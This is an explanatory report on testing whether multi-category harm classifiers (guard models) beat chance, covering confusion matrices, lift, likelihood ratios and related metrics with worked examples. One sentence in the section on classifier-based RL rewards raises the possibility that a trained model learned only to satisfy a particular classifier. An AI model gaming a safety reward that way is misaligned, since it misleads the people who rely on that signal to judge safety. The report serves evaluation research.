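# Testing Whether a Multi-Category Harm Classifier Beats Chance on Every Category

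## What does a multi-category harm classifier do, and what does its confusion matrix record?

A harm classifier is a model that takes a piece of text, usually a chatbot's output or a user's message to a chatbot, and labels it as safe or as a particular kind of harm. These classifiers are also called guard models, safeguards or guardrails. Most current ones are language models tuned for this one task. The open ones have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, according to da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*.

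Harmful text is rare in ordinary traffic, and some kinds are much rarer than others, so a classifier can score well overall while only guessing on one kind. *Mathematical Characterization of Better-than-Random Multiclass Models* (Foulle, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which a classifier with any number of categories does better than chance. These conditions apply beyond harm classifiers, and checking them requires only a table of counts called the confusion matrix.

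### Uses and taxonomies

The most familiar use is filtering. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models as monitors that block or flag harmful inputs and outputs while leaving the language model unchanged. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions of the guard model from Alibaba's Qwen Team. One classifies a finished response, and the other classifies each token as the language model produces it, so an operator can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

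Researchers also use harm classifiers to grade benchmark answers. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) gave Arabic language models 8,270 harmful prompts, written in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, and had guard models judge the replies. A classifier error here changes the tested model's safety score rather than letting harmful content through.

The classifier's verdict can serve as a reward in training. The Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. The reward was 1 if the classifier labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. This training raised the model's refusal rate outside its "thinking" mode from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a different reward that also scored helpfulness and penalized refusals, the rate was 5.3%. The team used other judges to measure the trained models' safety, in case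 the training had only taught them to satisfy this particular classifier.

Finally, an operator can run a classifier over stored conversations and count the labels to estimate how much harassment or fraud the traffic contains, though the classifier's errors will affect the count. Choi and colleagues did something similar when they used labels from OpenAI's moderation service to select harmful and harmless prompts from two large collections of real chats.

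These uses do not all require the same ability. A filter that blocks everything unsafe only needs the classifier to tell safe from unsafe, as did the Qwen Team's reward. An operator who sends threats to a human reviewer but lets insults pass also needs it to name the right category, as does anyone counting harms by kind.

Which names are available depends on the taxonomy. Qwen3Guard has eight harm categories for model outputs:

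- violence
- non-violent illegal acts
- sexual content
- personally identifiable information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation

A further category, jailbreak, applies only to user inputs. This report counts "safe" as a category, which makes nine for outputs. "Unethical acts" is very broad and includes hate speech, harassment, insults, threats, defamation and more. The industry consortium MLCommons uses 12 hazard categories, with hate speech and defamation separate, and Abdelnasser and colleagues adopted that scheme. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues merged the same 12 into seven, partly because some hazards had too little public training data, and their scheme puts hate speech and defamation in one category again. Choi and colleagues use 13 categories, including harassment and bullying. A per-category score therefore means little unless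 the reader knows which set of categories it uses.

### The confusion matrix and its rates

A confusion matrix compares a classifier's predictions with the true categories of the items in a test set, which must already be known. It has one row for each true category and one column for each category the classifier can predict, and each cell holds the number of items with that combination. (Some authors swap rows and columns. Foulle puts the true categories in the rows.) Each item must have exactly one true category and one predicted category. This is a restriction because some harm classifiers can give an item several labels at once.

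In this invented example, a classifier with three categories labels 100,000 chatbot outputs, of which 98,000 are safe, 1,500 are harassment and 500 are threats.

| True category | Labelled safe | Labelled harassment | Labelled threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95,060 | 1,960 | 980 | 98,000 |
| Harassment | 300 | 750 | 450 | 1,500 |
| Threats | 100 | 300 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 95,460 | 3,010 | 1,530 | 100,000 |

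The correct labels lie on the diagonal. They add up to 95,910, which gives an accuracy of 95.91%, and all but 850 of them belong to safe outputs.

A category's prevalence is the share of all items that truly belong to it, calculated as its row total divided by the grand total. Its prediction rate (Foulle's term is "detection prevalence") is the share of all items that the classifier labels with that category, rightly or wrongly, calculated as its column total divided by the grand total. For harassment, the prevalence is 1.5% and the prediction rate is 3.01%. The operator who counts labels in traffic gets the column totals, and in this example would report 3,010 cases of harassment when there are 1,500, and 1,530 threats when there are 500.

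Dividing each row by its own total gives the normalized confusion matrix:

| True category | Labelled safe | Labelled harassment | Labelled threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Harassment | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Threats | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The entry in row i and column j, written p(i,j), is the share of items in true category i that the classifier labels j. Every row sums to 1. The diagonal entry p(j,j) is the recall of category j, the share of its items that the classifier labels correctly. Here recall is 0.97 for safe outputs, 0.50 for harassment and 0.20 for threats.

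Normalizing removes the prevalences from the table. If the same classifier met traffic with ten times as many threats, and threats of the same sort, the counts in the bottom row would grow tenfold while its normalized entries stayed where they are, apart from chance variation. The prediction rate does depend on the mix. To compute it from the normalized matrix, one multiplies each entry in a column by the prevalence of its row and adds up the products:

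prediction rate of j = sum over all i of (prevalence of i) × p(i,j)

For threats this is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.015 × 0.30 + 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.0153. Safe outputs contribute 0.0098 of that, nearly two thirds, because they make up 98% of all outputs, even though the classifier labels only 1% of them as threats.

Precision is calculated from a category's column rather than its row. It is the share of items given a label that truly belong to the category. This is 750 of 3,010 for harassment and 100 of 1,530 for threats. A category's false-positive rate is the share of items outside it that receive its label. For threats, 99,500 outputs lie outside the category and 980 + 450 = 1,430 of them receive the label, so the rate is 1.44%.

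| Category | Prevalence | Prediction rate | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 98.0% | 95.46% | 97.0% | 99.6% | 20.0% |
| Harassment | 1.5% | 3.01% | 50.0% | 24.9% | 2.29% |
| Threats | 0.5% | 1.53% | 20.0% | 6.5% | 1.44% |

Papers on harm classifiers often use "false-positive rate" differently, to mean the share of safe items that receive any harm label. In the example, this rate is 2,940 of 98,000, or 3%. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured it on 600 harmless prompts, many chosen because they look harmful.

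Precision needs careful interpretation because it depends on how common harmful text is. On da Cruz Filho and colleagues' benchmark, Llama Guard 3 8B, a widely used guard from Meta, flagged 73.6% of the harmful prompts and 4.8% of the harmless ones, and 99.3% of what it flagged was harmful. But about nine tenths of that benchmark is harmful text. If the same classifier kept those two flagging rates but only 2% of traffic were harmful, as in the invented example, its precision would be about 24%.

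The "true" category is itself an assigned label, so a confusion matrix cannot separate a classifier's errors from a labeller's. Choi and colleagues had three language models categorize each item and kept it only if at least two chose the same category. They discarded items that all three models considered unsafe but placed in three different categories, which removed 4.8% of their domain-specific samples. This filter makes the rows cleaner, but it also removes some of the items a classifier would be most likely to confuse. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues translated the categories of existing benchmarks into their own seven, and they say they have not measured how well the result agrees with human judgment.

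### Catching harm and naming it

A classifier catches a harmful item when it gives the item any harm label, and names it when that label is the right one. Papers report both abilities "per category". If the classifier labels a threat as harassment, it has caught the threat but not named it. The confusion matrix records a mistake, even though a filter that blocks every item with a harm label would have stopped the threat.

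In the example, the classifier catches 1,200 of the 1,500 harassing outputs and 400 of the 500 threats, or 80% of each. It names the correct category for 750 of the harassing outputs and 100 of the threats. Recall for threats is therefore 80% if recall means the share caught, and 20% if it means the share named correctly.

The gap can grow when a paper reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, give F1 scores for 14 categories of unsafe prompt in the WildGuardMix test set, ranging from 86.57% for social stereotypes and unfair discrimination to 100% for toxic language and hate speech. Their guard, ARBITER, labels user prompts only as safe or unsafe, so these scores can only measure how well it detects unsafe prompts in each category, not how well it identifies the category. Islam and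 colleagues do not explain how they assign false alarms on safe prompts to categories, and there is no obvious way to do so with a binary classifier. If each score covers only harmful prompts, false alarms are impossible, so precision is 100% and an F1 of 86.57% corresponds to a recall of about 76%.

The same procedure would give the invented classifier an F1 of 88.9% for threats, based on 400 caught, 100 missed and no false positives. The F1 is only 9.9% when calculated from the full matrix, which counts a threat as a true positive only if the classifier labels it as a threat, and which also includes false alarms. Either number could appear in a table under the heading "F1 by category".

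Da Cruz Filho and colleagues measure naming the category separately from deciding whether to block or pass a prompt. On a subset of 1,176 harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 for naming ranges from 0.384 on illicit acts to 0.775 on physical harm. The 73.6% comes from a separate table that collapses all seven categories into a single block-or-pass decision. They also find that when a harmful prompt is missed, the models usually label it "safe" rather than as a neighbouring harm. The invented classifier instead labels most threats as harassment, so a real classifier need not make the same kind of errors as the example.

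How well a classifier names the category of harm can also be tested separately, using only harmful items. The Qwen Team tested Qwen3Guard's category labels this way, on unsafe prompts and responses. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers images as well as text, includes a confusion matrix for 3,900 examples that all carry a harm category. Its 8-billion-parameter guard put 2,990 of them, or 76.7%, in the right category. The most common error was labelling "unfair content" as "toxic content", which happened 26 times and is a mistake a human reader might also make.

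A matrix of this kind has no row for safe items. Removing the safe row from the invented example leaves the normalized entries for harassment and threats unchanged, so recall and any comparison between two harm rows stay the same. But precision rises from 24.9% to 71.4% for harassment and from 6.5% to 18.2% for threats, because the table no longer includes the 2,940 false alarms on safe outputs. The prediction rate for harassment rises from 3.01% to 52.5%.

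## What does it mean to beat chance on one category?

A classifier does no better than chance if its labels are statistically independent of the true categories. An operator then learns nothing about an item's true category from its label. Foulle calls such a classifier uninformative rather than random, because the definition also covers a classifier that labels everything "safe", which is not random.

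### Guessing in a confusion matrix

If the labels carry no information, threats receive the label "harassment" exactly as often as safe outputs do, and the same goes for every other label. The rows of the normalized confusion matrix are then all equal, and each is simply the list of prediction rates. An uninformative classifier with the same prediction rates as the invented one would have the row 0.9546, 0.0301, 0.0153 three times over. On the same 100,000 outputs it would produce, on average, these counts:

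| True category | Labelled safe | Labelled harassment | Labelled threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 93,551 | 2,950 | 1,499 | 98,000 |
| Harassment | 1,432 | 45 | 23 | 1,500 |
| Threats | 477 | 15 | 8 | 500 |
| Total | 95,460 | 3,010 | 1,530 | 100,000 |

These rows differ because the categories differ in size, but apart from rounding each is a multiple of the same row, so the matrix has rank 1. Foulle proves the converse, so a classifier is uninformative exactly when its confusion matrix has rank 1. In a rank-1 matrix, the columns that aren't all zeros are multiples of one another, so each is also a multiple of their sum, which is the column of row totals. Each label therefore goes to the same share of every true category, which means the label is independent of the true category.

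The classifier that always answers "safe" has 1, 0, 0 in every normalized row. It never finds a harmful output, but its accuracy on the example is 98%, compared with 95.91% for the invented classifier. Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, gives a similar example about exams. If students guess on a test with K options per question, someone who predicts that they will get every question wrong will be right 1 − 1/K of the time. With five options, that person will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the students.

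### Lift

Lift compares a category's recall with the recall that guessing would give it. A guesser labels every category's items "threats" at the same rate, namely the prediction rate, so the comparison is

lift of j = recall of j / prediction rate of j

For threats this is 0.20 / 0.0153, or 13.1. An uninformative classifier has a lift of 1 on every category it predicts.

Written out in counts, the same number is (100 / 500) / (1,530 / 100,000). Swapping the 500 and the 1,530 does not change the result, and it gives (100 / 1,530) / (500 / 100,000), which is precision divided by prevalence:

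lift of j = precision of j / prevalence of j

A guesser labels items "threats" at random, so about 0.5% of the items it labels will be threats, the same share as in the traffic overall. The invented classifier's precision on threats is 6.5%, which is 13.1 times as high. Berrar's *Performance Measures for Binary Classification* calls this ratio lift and illustrates it with a test set in which half the cases are positive. A model that labels four cases positive and is right about three has a lift of 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, since guessing would get two right on average.

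Lift is also the ratio of the number of correct labels observed to the number expected under independence. Hahsler and Hornik (2008), in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, use this form for shopping data, to measure whether customers buy two products together more often than they would if the purchases were unrelated. For threats, the observed count is 100 and the expected count is 7.65 before rounding.

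The lift conditions require every category's lift to be at least 1, so a classifier with m categories has m conditions to meet. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that it meets them all. Foulle gives an example with nine items, three in each of three categories. The classifier gets none of the first category right, two of the second and all three of the third. Its accuracy is 5/9, well above the 1/3 expected from guessing on a balanced test set. But it applies the first label once, to an item from the second category, so the first category has a prediction rate of 1/9, a recall of 0 and a lift of 0.

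"At least 1" includes exactly 1, so the conditions only rule out doing worse than chance. Beating chance on a category requires a lift above 1. The lift is also undefined when a classifier never uses a label, because recall and prediction rate are then both zero. Foulle avoids this by reading the condition as "recall is at least as large as the prediction rate", which is always defined. Under that reading, the "always safe" classifier meets every lift condition with exact equality.

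The invented classifier has a lift of 1.02 on safe outputs, 16.6 on harassment and 13.1 on threats. It meets all three lift conditions but fails the stricter likelihood-ratio conditions.

### One category against the rest

The lift for threats depends on four numbers: the threats labelled "threats", all the threats, all the items labelled "threats" and all the items. How the classifier sorts the other items between "safe" and "harassment" does not enter into it. One can therefore merge those two categories, in both the rows and the columns, and get the same lift from a smaller table:

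| True category | Labelled other | Labelled threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 98,070 | 1,430 | 99,500 |
| Threats | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 98,470 | 1,530 | 100,000 |

This is the one-versus-rest reduction, which turns a classifier with m categories into m two-category classifiers, each separating one category from all the others. The lift conditions hold exactly when none of these m classifiers does worse than chance.

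The reduction discards some information. It combines the 300 threats that the classifier labelled "harassment" and the 100 that it labelled "safe" into a single cell of 400, and it combines the false alarms from harassing outputs and from safe ones into a single cell of 1,430.

What it gains is access to the older theory of two-category tests, which has several measures of performance relative to chance. Call the four cells a, b, c and d, reading across the top row and then the bottom row, and let n be their sum. The lift for threats is dn / ((c + d)(b + d)), so it is above 1 when

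d(a + b + c + d) > (c + d)(b + d)

Multiplying out both sides and cancelling the shared terms leaves ad > bc. The difference ad − bc is the determinant of the table. Here it is 98,070 × 100 − 1,430 × 400 = 9,235,000, which is positive.

Three other common measures have the same numerator:

- Youden's J is the category's recall minus its false-positive rate. In counts it equals (ad − bc) / ((a + b)(c + d)).
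- Cohen's kappa is the accuracy in excess of what guessing at the same prediction rates would achieve, as a share of the largest possible excess. It equals 2(ad − bc) / ((a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)).
- The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between truth and prediction, with each coded as 0 or 1. It equals (ad − bc) divided by the square root of (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d).

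If both rows and both columns contain some items, the denominators are positive. All three measures are then positive exactly when ad > bc, which is also when the lift is above 1, and all are zero when the classifier is uninformative. All three therefore lead to the same conclusion about whether a two-category classifier beats chance. The conclusion is also the same whichever category the evaluator treats as positive, because relabelling swaps a with d and b with c, which leaves the determinant unchanged.

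Researchers disagree about which measure's size best shows how good a classifier is. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, describe unbalanced cases in which the worse of two classifiers gets the higher kappa. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer the Matthews coefficient. They show that it equals J multiplied by a positive factor that depends on the prevalence and the prediction rate, so the two always have the same sign but can rank classifiers differently. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer J, or equivalently balanced accuracy, for choosing a model to judge other models' outputs.

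Their argument matters to an operator who counts labels in traffic. When the share of threats in the traffic rises, the share labeled as threats rises by J times as much. With the invented classifier, J for threats is 0.20 − 0.0144 = 0.186. If 1,000 more of every 100,000 outputs were threats, replacing safe and harassing outputs in proportion to their shares, the operator would see only about 186 more threat labels. An uninformative classifier has a J of 0, so it would label the same number of outputs as threats however many there were.

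These results do not carry over neatly to the determinant of a larger matrix. With two categories, a determinant of zero means that the classifier is uninformative, but with three the classifier can still be informative. Foulle gives a balanced example with rows (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The last two rows are identical, so the determinant is zero, but the lifts are 1.5, 1.2 and 1. This classifier cannot tell the second category from the third, but it can partly separate both from the first.

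### How little a high lift can promise

A lift of 13.1 on threats is large, but the recall is only 20% and the precision 6.5%. A reviewer who read every output labelled "threats" would get through about 15 outputs for each real threat, and would never see four fifths of the real threats.

Both descriptions are accurate. The lift is high because guessing does so badly on a rare category. A guesser that applied the label 1,530 times would be right about eight times. A classifier that applied it equally often and was right exactly eight times would have a lift of 1.05, which meets the condition. Its recall would be 1.6% and its precision 0.5%. The condition requires much higher precision for safe outputs. A classifier that applies the label "safe" 95,460 times has to be right at least 93,551 times.

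Rarity also determines how high lift can go. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the prevalence, which is 200 for threats, 66.7 for harassment and 1.02 for safe outputs. Recall cannot exceed 100% either, so lift also cannot exceed 1 divided by the prediction rate. The smaller of the two limits applies, as Vu, Clark and colleagues (2019) point out in *The index lift in data mining has a close relationship*. The invented classifier labels three times as many outputs "threats" as there are threats, so its lift on threats cannot exceed 65.4 unless it uses the label less often.

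This is why the lifts of different categories do not work as grades. The invented classifier's lowest lift is on safe outputs, the category it handles best by the other measures:

| Category | Lift | Ceiling (1 / prevalence) | Youden's J | Cohen's kappa | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Harassment | 16.6 | 66.7 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Threats | 13.1 | 200 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

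Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues (2013), in *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules*, illustrate the problem with two association rules that both have a lift of 1.95, although the highest possible lift is 2 for one and 10 for the other. They suggest rescaling each lift to show how far it lies between its own lowest and highest possible values, which makes the two results 0.975 and 0.195. When the limits are set by the prevalences and prediction rates, the invented classifier's rescaled lifts are 0.80 for safe outputs, 0.50 for harassment and 0.20 for threats, which is a more sensible order. But chance no longer has a fixed place on the scale. A guesser with the same prediction rates would score about 0.05 on safe outputs and 0.02 on threats, so an evaluator would still need the original lift to see whether a category beats chance.

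Lift also changes with the mix of traffic, even when the classifier stays the same. If threats made up 5% of outputs instead of 0.5%, and the other outputs kept their old proportions, recall for threats would not change, but lift would fall from 13.1 to 8.5. If threats made up half of all outputs, lift would be 1.9. A team that enriches its test set with rare harms, as most teams have to, will therefore measure a lower lift than the classifier has in deployment.

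Vu and colleagues found the same problem in health research when they compared lift with relative risk, which is the rate of an outcome among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. By their conversion formula, a lift of 1.2 corresponds to a relative risk of 1.20 if 1% of people are exposed, and 2.25 if 70% are. They conclude that lift is hard to use for comparing the strength of associations.

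Even when prevalence is equal, the classifier with the higher lift is not always the more useful one. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a safety policy. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B finds 47 and raises 69. Their lifts, calculated from these counts, are 3.9 for A and 4.9 for B, while J is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B. Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because it preserves more of the difference between two models' violation rates. An operator with few human reviewers might reasonably choose B, because 41% of its alarms are correct, compared with 32% of A's.

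Rare categories can also get high lifts by luck. Hahsler and Hornik simulated a month of purchases at a grocery store with 169 kinds of product, each bought independently of the rest, so every true lift was 1. Even after they excluded pairs that appeared together in fewer than 0.1% of transactions, 50 rules linking two products had a lift above 2, and the highest lifts were for pairs just frequent enough to be included.

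## Why are the lift conditions not enough, and what do the likelihood ratios add?

The invented classifier has a lift of 13.1 on threats, yet it applies the label "threats" to 30% of harassing outputs and only 20% of actual threats. Lift doesn't reveal this because it compares threats with all other outputs together, and 98.5% of those are safe.

Foulle derives stricter conditions from two requirements. First, each one-versus-rest classifier should do at least as well as chance, as the lift conditions require. Second, the verdict should not depend on how many items of each category the test set contains. Copying every threat in the test set ten times, or throwing away half of the safe outputs, does not change the classifier.

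Precision fails this requirement. Foulle's example is a two-category model that gets 999 of every 1,000 items right in both categories. Its precision is 99.9% on a balanced test set but falls to about 0.1% when the evaluator makes a million copies of each negative item.

With two categories, the second requirement follows automatically. Resampling multiplies the top row of the table by u and the bottom row by v, which multiplies the determinant ad − bc by uv, so its sign doesn't change. With three or more categories, the "other" row of a one-versus-rest table combines several categories, so resampling one of them changes the mix in that row and can change the sign.

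### A lift that falls below 1 when nothing about the classifier changes

Foulle's example has 15 items, five in each category:

| True category | Labelled first | Labelled second | Labelled third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |

The recalls are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and the prediction rates are 5/15, 4/15 and 6/15. The lifts are therefore 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, and the classifier meets all three lift conditions.

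Now triple the second category:

| True category | Labelled first | Labelled second | Labelled third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Second | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 6 | 25 |

The recalls are the same as before, but the prediction rate of the first label has risen to 11/25, or 0.44. The first category's lift is now 0.4 / 0.44 = 0.91, which is worse than chance. The other two lifts are 1.25 and 3.33.

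The classifier was already flawed on the original test set, because it gives the first label to 40% of the first category but 60% of the second. It gives that label to none of the third. The second and third categories are the same size in that test set, so together they receive the first label 30% of the time, which is less than the first category's 40%. Doubling the second category raises that 30% to 40%, which makes the lift exactly 1. Tripling it raises the rate to 45%, which puts the lift below 1. Foulle believes that nobody had described this effect before.

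### The likelihood ratios

The comparison that caused the trouble was between two entries in the same column of the normalized confusion matrix. The likelihood ratio makes that comparison directly:

LR(i,j) = p(j,j) / p(i,j)

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which label j goes to items that really are j, divided by the rate at which it goes to items of category i. In Foulle's example, LR(second, first) is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 before and after the tripling, because resampling does not change the normalized entries. With two categories, this is the likelihood ratio doctors use for diagnostic tests, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate.

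A short identity connects these ratios to lift. For any label j,

recall of j − prediction rate of j = sum over all i of (prevalence of i) × (p(j,j) − p(i,j))

The proof starts with the prediction rate of j, which is the sum of (prevalence of i) × p(i,j) over all categories i. The prevalences add up to 1, so the recall p(j,j) equals the sum of (prevalence of i) × p(j,j). Subtracting one sum from the other, term by term, gives the right-hand side.

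For threats in the invented example, the left-hand side is 0.20 − 0.0153 = 0.1847. On the right-hand side, safe outputs contribute 0.98 × (0.20 − 0.01) = 0.1862, harassing outputs contribute 0.015 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.0015, and threats contribute zero. The sum includes the failure against harassment, but the safe term is 124 times as large.

The identity shows that the likelihood-ratio conditions hold exactly when the lift conditions hold at every prevalence. For one direction, if p(j,j) is at least p(i,j) for every i, then no term in the sum is negative, so the recall of j is at least its prediction rate whatever the prevalences are.

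For the other direction, suppose that one condition fails, so that p(i,j) is larger than p(j,j) for some i. As category i's share of the test set approaches 100%, the sum approaches its i-th term, p(j,j) − p(i,j), which is negative. The lift of j therefore drops below 1 before that share reaches 100%. In the limit, the lift of j becomes LR(i,j), if some items of category i get label j. In Foulle's example, the first category's lift falls towards 0.67 as the second category's share approaches 100%.

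An evaluator therefore doesn't have to try different mixes, because m(m−1) comparisons within one table cover all of the infinitely many possibilities. The comparisons can be done on the raw counts by cross-multiplying. For threats against harassment, the condition is that 100 × 1,500 should be at least 450 × 500. The products are 150,000 and 225,000, so the condition fails.

### The full definition

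Foulle calls a classifier "decent", meaning better than chance, if it meets two conditions:

- In every column of the normalized confusion matrix, the diagonal entry is the largest, or ties for the largest.
- In at least one column, some other entry is strictly smaller than the diagonal one.

A classifier that meets the first condition but not the second has constant columns, so all its rows are equal and it is uninformative. Foulle calls everything else "bad".

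A "bad" classifier assigns at least one label at a higher rate to items from some other category than to items from the label's own category. It need not be worse than guessing overall, and it may carry plenty of information, as the invented classifier does.

The check compares entries within each column, not each row. Harassment has the largest entry in its row, 0.50, because harassing outputs get the label "harassment" more often than any other. The category still fails because threats get that label 60% of the time. Unless the test set is balanced, the entries have to be normalized first. In the raw counts, the 1,960 safe outputs are the largest number in the "harassment" column only because the test set contains so many safe outputs.

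A classifier can pass while doing only slightly better than guessing. Foulle gives a balanced example whose confusion matrix has rows (11, 10, 9), (10, 10, 10) and (9, 9, 12). The classifier gets 33 of 90 items right, against 30 expected from guessing, and every diagonal entry is the largest in its column or tied for largest.

Overall scores cannot replace the check. A better-than-chance classifier always has an average recall above 1/m and positive values for the multi-category versions of Cohen's kappa and the Matthews coefficient, but a classifier with such scores can still fail the check. One member of a family of matrices that Foulle describes has the normalized rows (0.20, 0.55, 0.25), (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). Its average recall is 0.40, above 1/3, and its kappa on a balanced test set is 0.10. It fails in the first two columns, since the first label goes to 20% of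 its own category and 25% of each of the others, and the second label goes to 50% of its own category and 55% of the first.

### What each label is evidence for

The first condition, Foulle's, is equivalent to a requirement on maximum-likelihood estimates. Given a label as evidence about the unknown true category, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the category that makes that label most probable. For every label, this estimate should be the category the label names.

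For the invented classifier, each of the two harm labels is better evidence for the other harm than for the one it names. The label "threats" has probability 0.01 if the output is safe, 0.30 if it is harassment and 0.20 if it is a threat, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is harassment. The label "harassment" has probabilities 0.02, 0.50 and 0.60 in the same three cases, so the estimate is a threat.

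The most probable category depends on prevalence as well as likelihood, so it can differ from the maximum-likelihood estimate. Of the 1,530 outputs labelled "threats", 980 are safe, so "safe" would be the best single guess about any of them. The conditions test which way a label moves the odds, not whether the label is probably right.

Across all outputs, there is one threat for every three harassing outputs. Among outputs labelled "threats", there are 100 threats and 450 harassing outputs, or one threat for every 4.5. The label therefore multiplies the odds of a threat relative to harassment by 0.67, which is the likelihood ratio. Relative to safe text, it multiplies the odds of a threat by 20, from one threat for every 196 safe outputs to one for every 9.8. A reviewer who sees the label has good reason to suspect harm, and some reason to think the harm is not a threat.

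This suggests repairing the classifier by reading each label as the category it is best evidence for, which here means swapping "harassment" and "threats". The swapped classifier has a recall of 30% on harassment and 60% on threats, and it meets all six conditions. But it labels fewer harmful outputs correctly, 750 instead of 850, because harassment is three times as common as threats and its recall has dropped. An operator who knows the mix of categories, expects it to last and cares only about the total number of correct labels should leave the labels as they are. The likelihood-ratio conditions are for someone who needs each label to be best evidence for the category it names, whatever the mix.

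Swapping labels repairs every two-category classifier that does worse than chance, but it doesn't always work with more categories. In Foulle's 15-item example, the largest entries of the three columns are in the second, second and third rows. None is in the first row, so no rearrangement of the labels can produce a better-than-chance classifier. Reading every label as its maximum-likelihood category would merge the first label into the second, and the classifier would never predict the first category. The result passes only because the test can't fail a label that the classifier never uses.

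### What the conditions mean for harm

For a harm classifier, the conditions involve three kinds of mistake: passing harm as safe, raising false alarms on safe text, and giving a harm the wrong name. Here are all six for the invented classifier:

| Kind of mistake | Comparison | Rates | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm passed as safe | "Safe" on safe text, against harassment | 0.97, 0.20 | 4.85 |
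| Harm passed as safe | "Safe" on safe text, against threats | 0.97, 0.20 | 4.85 |
| False alarm | "Harassment" on harassment, against safe text | 0.50, 0.02 | 25 |
| False alarm | "Threats" on threats, against safe text | 0.20, 0.01 | 20 |
| Misnaming | "Harassment" on harassment, against threats | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Misnaming | "Threats" on threats, against harassment | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.67 |

The conditions in the safe column require the classifier to flag each kind of harm at least as often as it flags safe text. The invented classifier meets them, because it catches 80% of each harm and flags 3% of safe text. These are the only conditions that matter for a filter that blocks everything with a harm label. If one failed, the filter would let that kind of harm through more often than safe text.

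The false-alarm conditions require the classifier to apply each harm label to its own category at least at the rate it applies that label to safe text. This matters to an operator who counts labels. If the classifier applied a "self-harm" label to 2% of safe outputs and 1% of outputs about self-harm, a rise in the label could mean there was less self-harm in the traffic.

Both of these tests are easy to pass for any classifier that handles safe text well. Each row adds up to 1, so p(i,j) is at most 1 − p(i,i). If the recalls of two categories add up to at least 1, then 1 − p(i,i) is at most p(j,j), and both conditions between the two categories must hold. The invented classifier's recall on safe text is 0.97, so any harm category with a recall of at least 0.03 passes both its conditions against safe text. The recalls for harassment and threats are 0.50 and 0.20, which add up to only 0.70,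 so this argument doesn't show whether that pair meets the conditions.

The conditions most likely to fail are therefore those between one harm and another, which are also the most numerous. With h harm categories, there are h conditions in the safe column, h for false alarms and h(h−1) for misnaming. For the eight harm categories that Qwen3Guard uses on outputs, the counts are 8, 8 and 56, and anyone who needs the right name for a harm relies on the 56 misnaming conditions.

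A misnaming failure can come from poor detection as well as from confusion between categories. Suppose another classifier labels 75% of threats as safe, 10% as harassment and 15% as threats, while it labels 20% of harassing outputs as safe, 60% as harassment and 20% as threats. It fails the condition for "threats" against harassment, with a ratio of 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. Yet it correctly names 60% of the threats it catches, and mislabels only 25% of the harassing outputs it catches as threats. It distinguishes the two fairly well but fails because it misses three quarters of the threats, so training it to distinguish threats from harassment would help little.

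The invented classifier has a different problem. It catches most of both harms but mixes up their names, so it fails in both directions.

### Do the rates stay fixed?

The second requirement treats each row of the normalized matrix as a property of the classifier. This holds for a resampled test set, because copying items does not change how the classifier labels them. In next month's traffic, the rows stay fixed only if each category keeps the same content while its share changes, which is how *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) defines prevalence shift. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) plots common metrics against prevalence, with sensitivity held at 0.8 and specificity at 0.9, and cautions that the curves do not describe a classifier whose behaviour changes with the class mix.

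Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that it is often unreasonable to expect fixed rates. They said the assumption fails when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different speeds, or when the class depends causally on the features the classifier uses.

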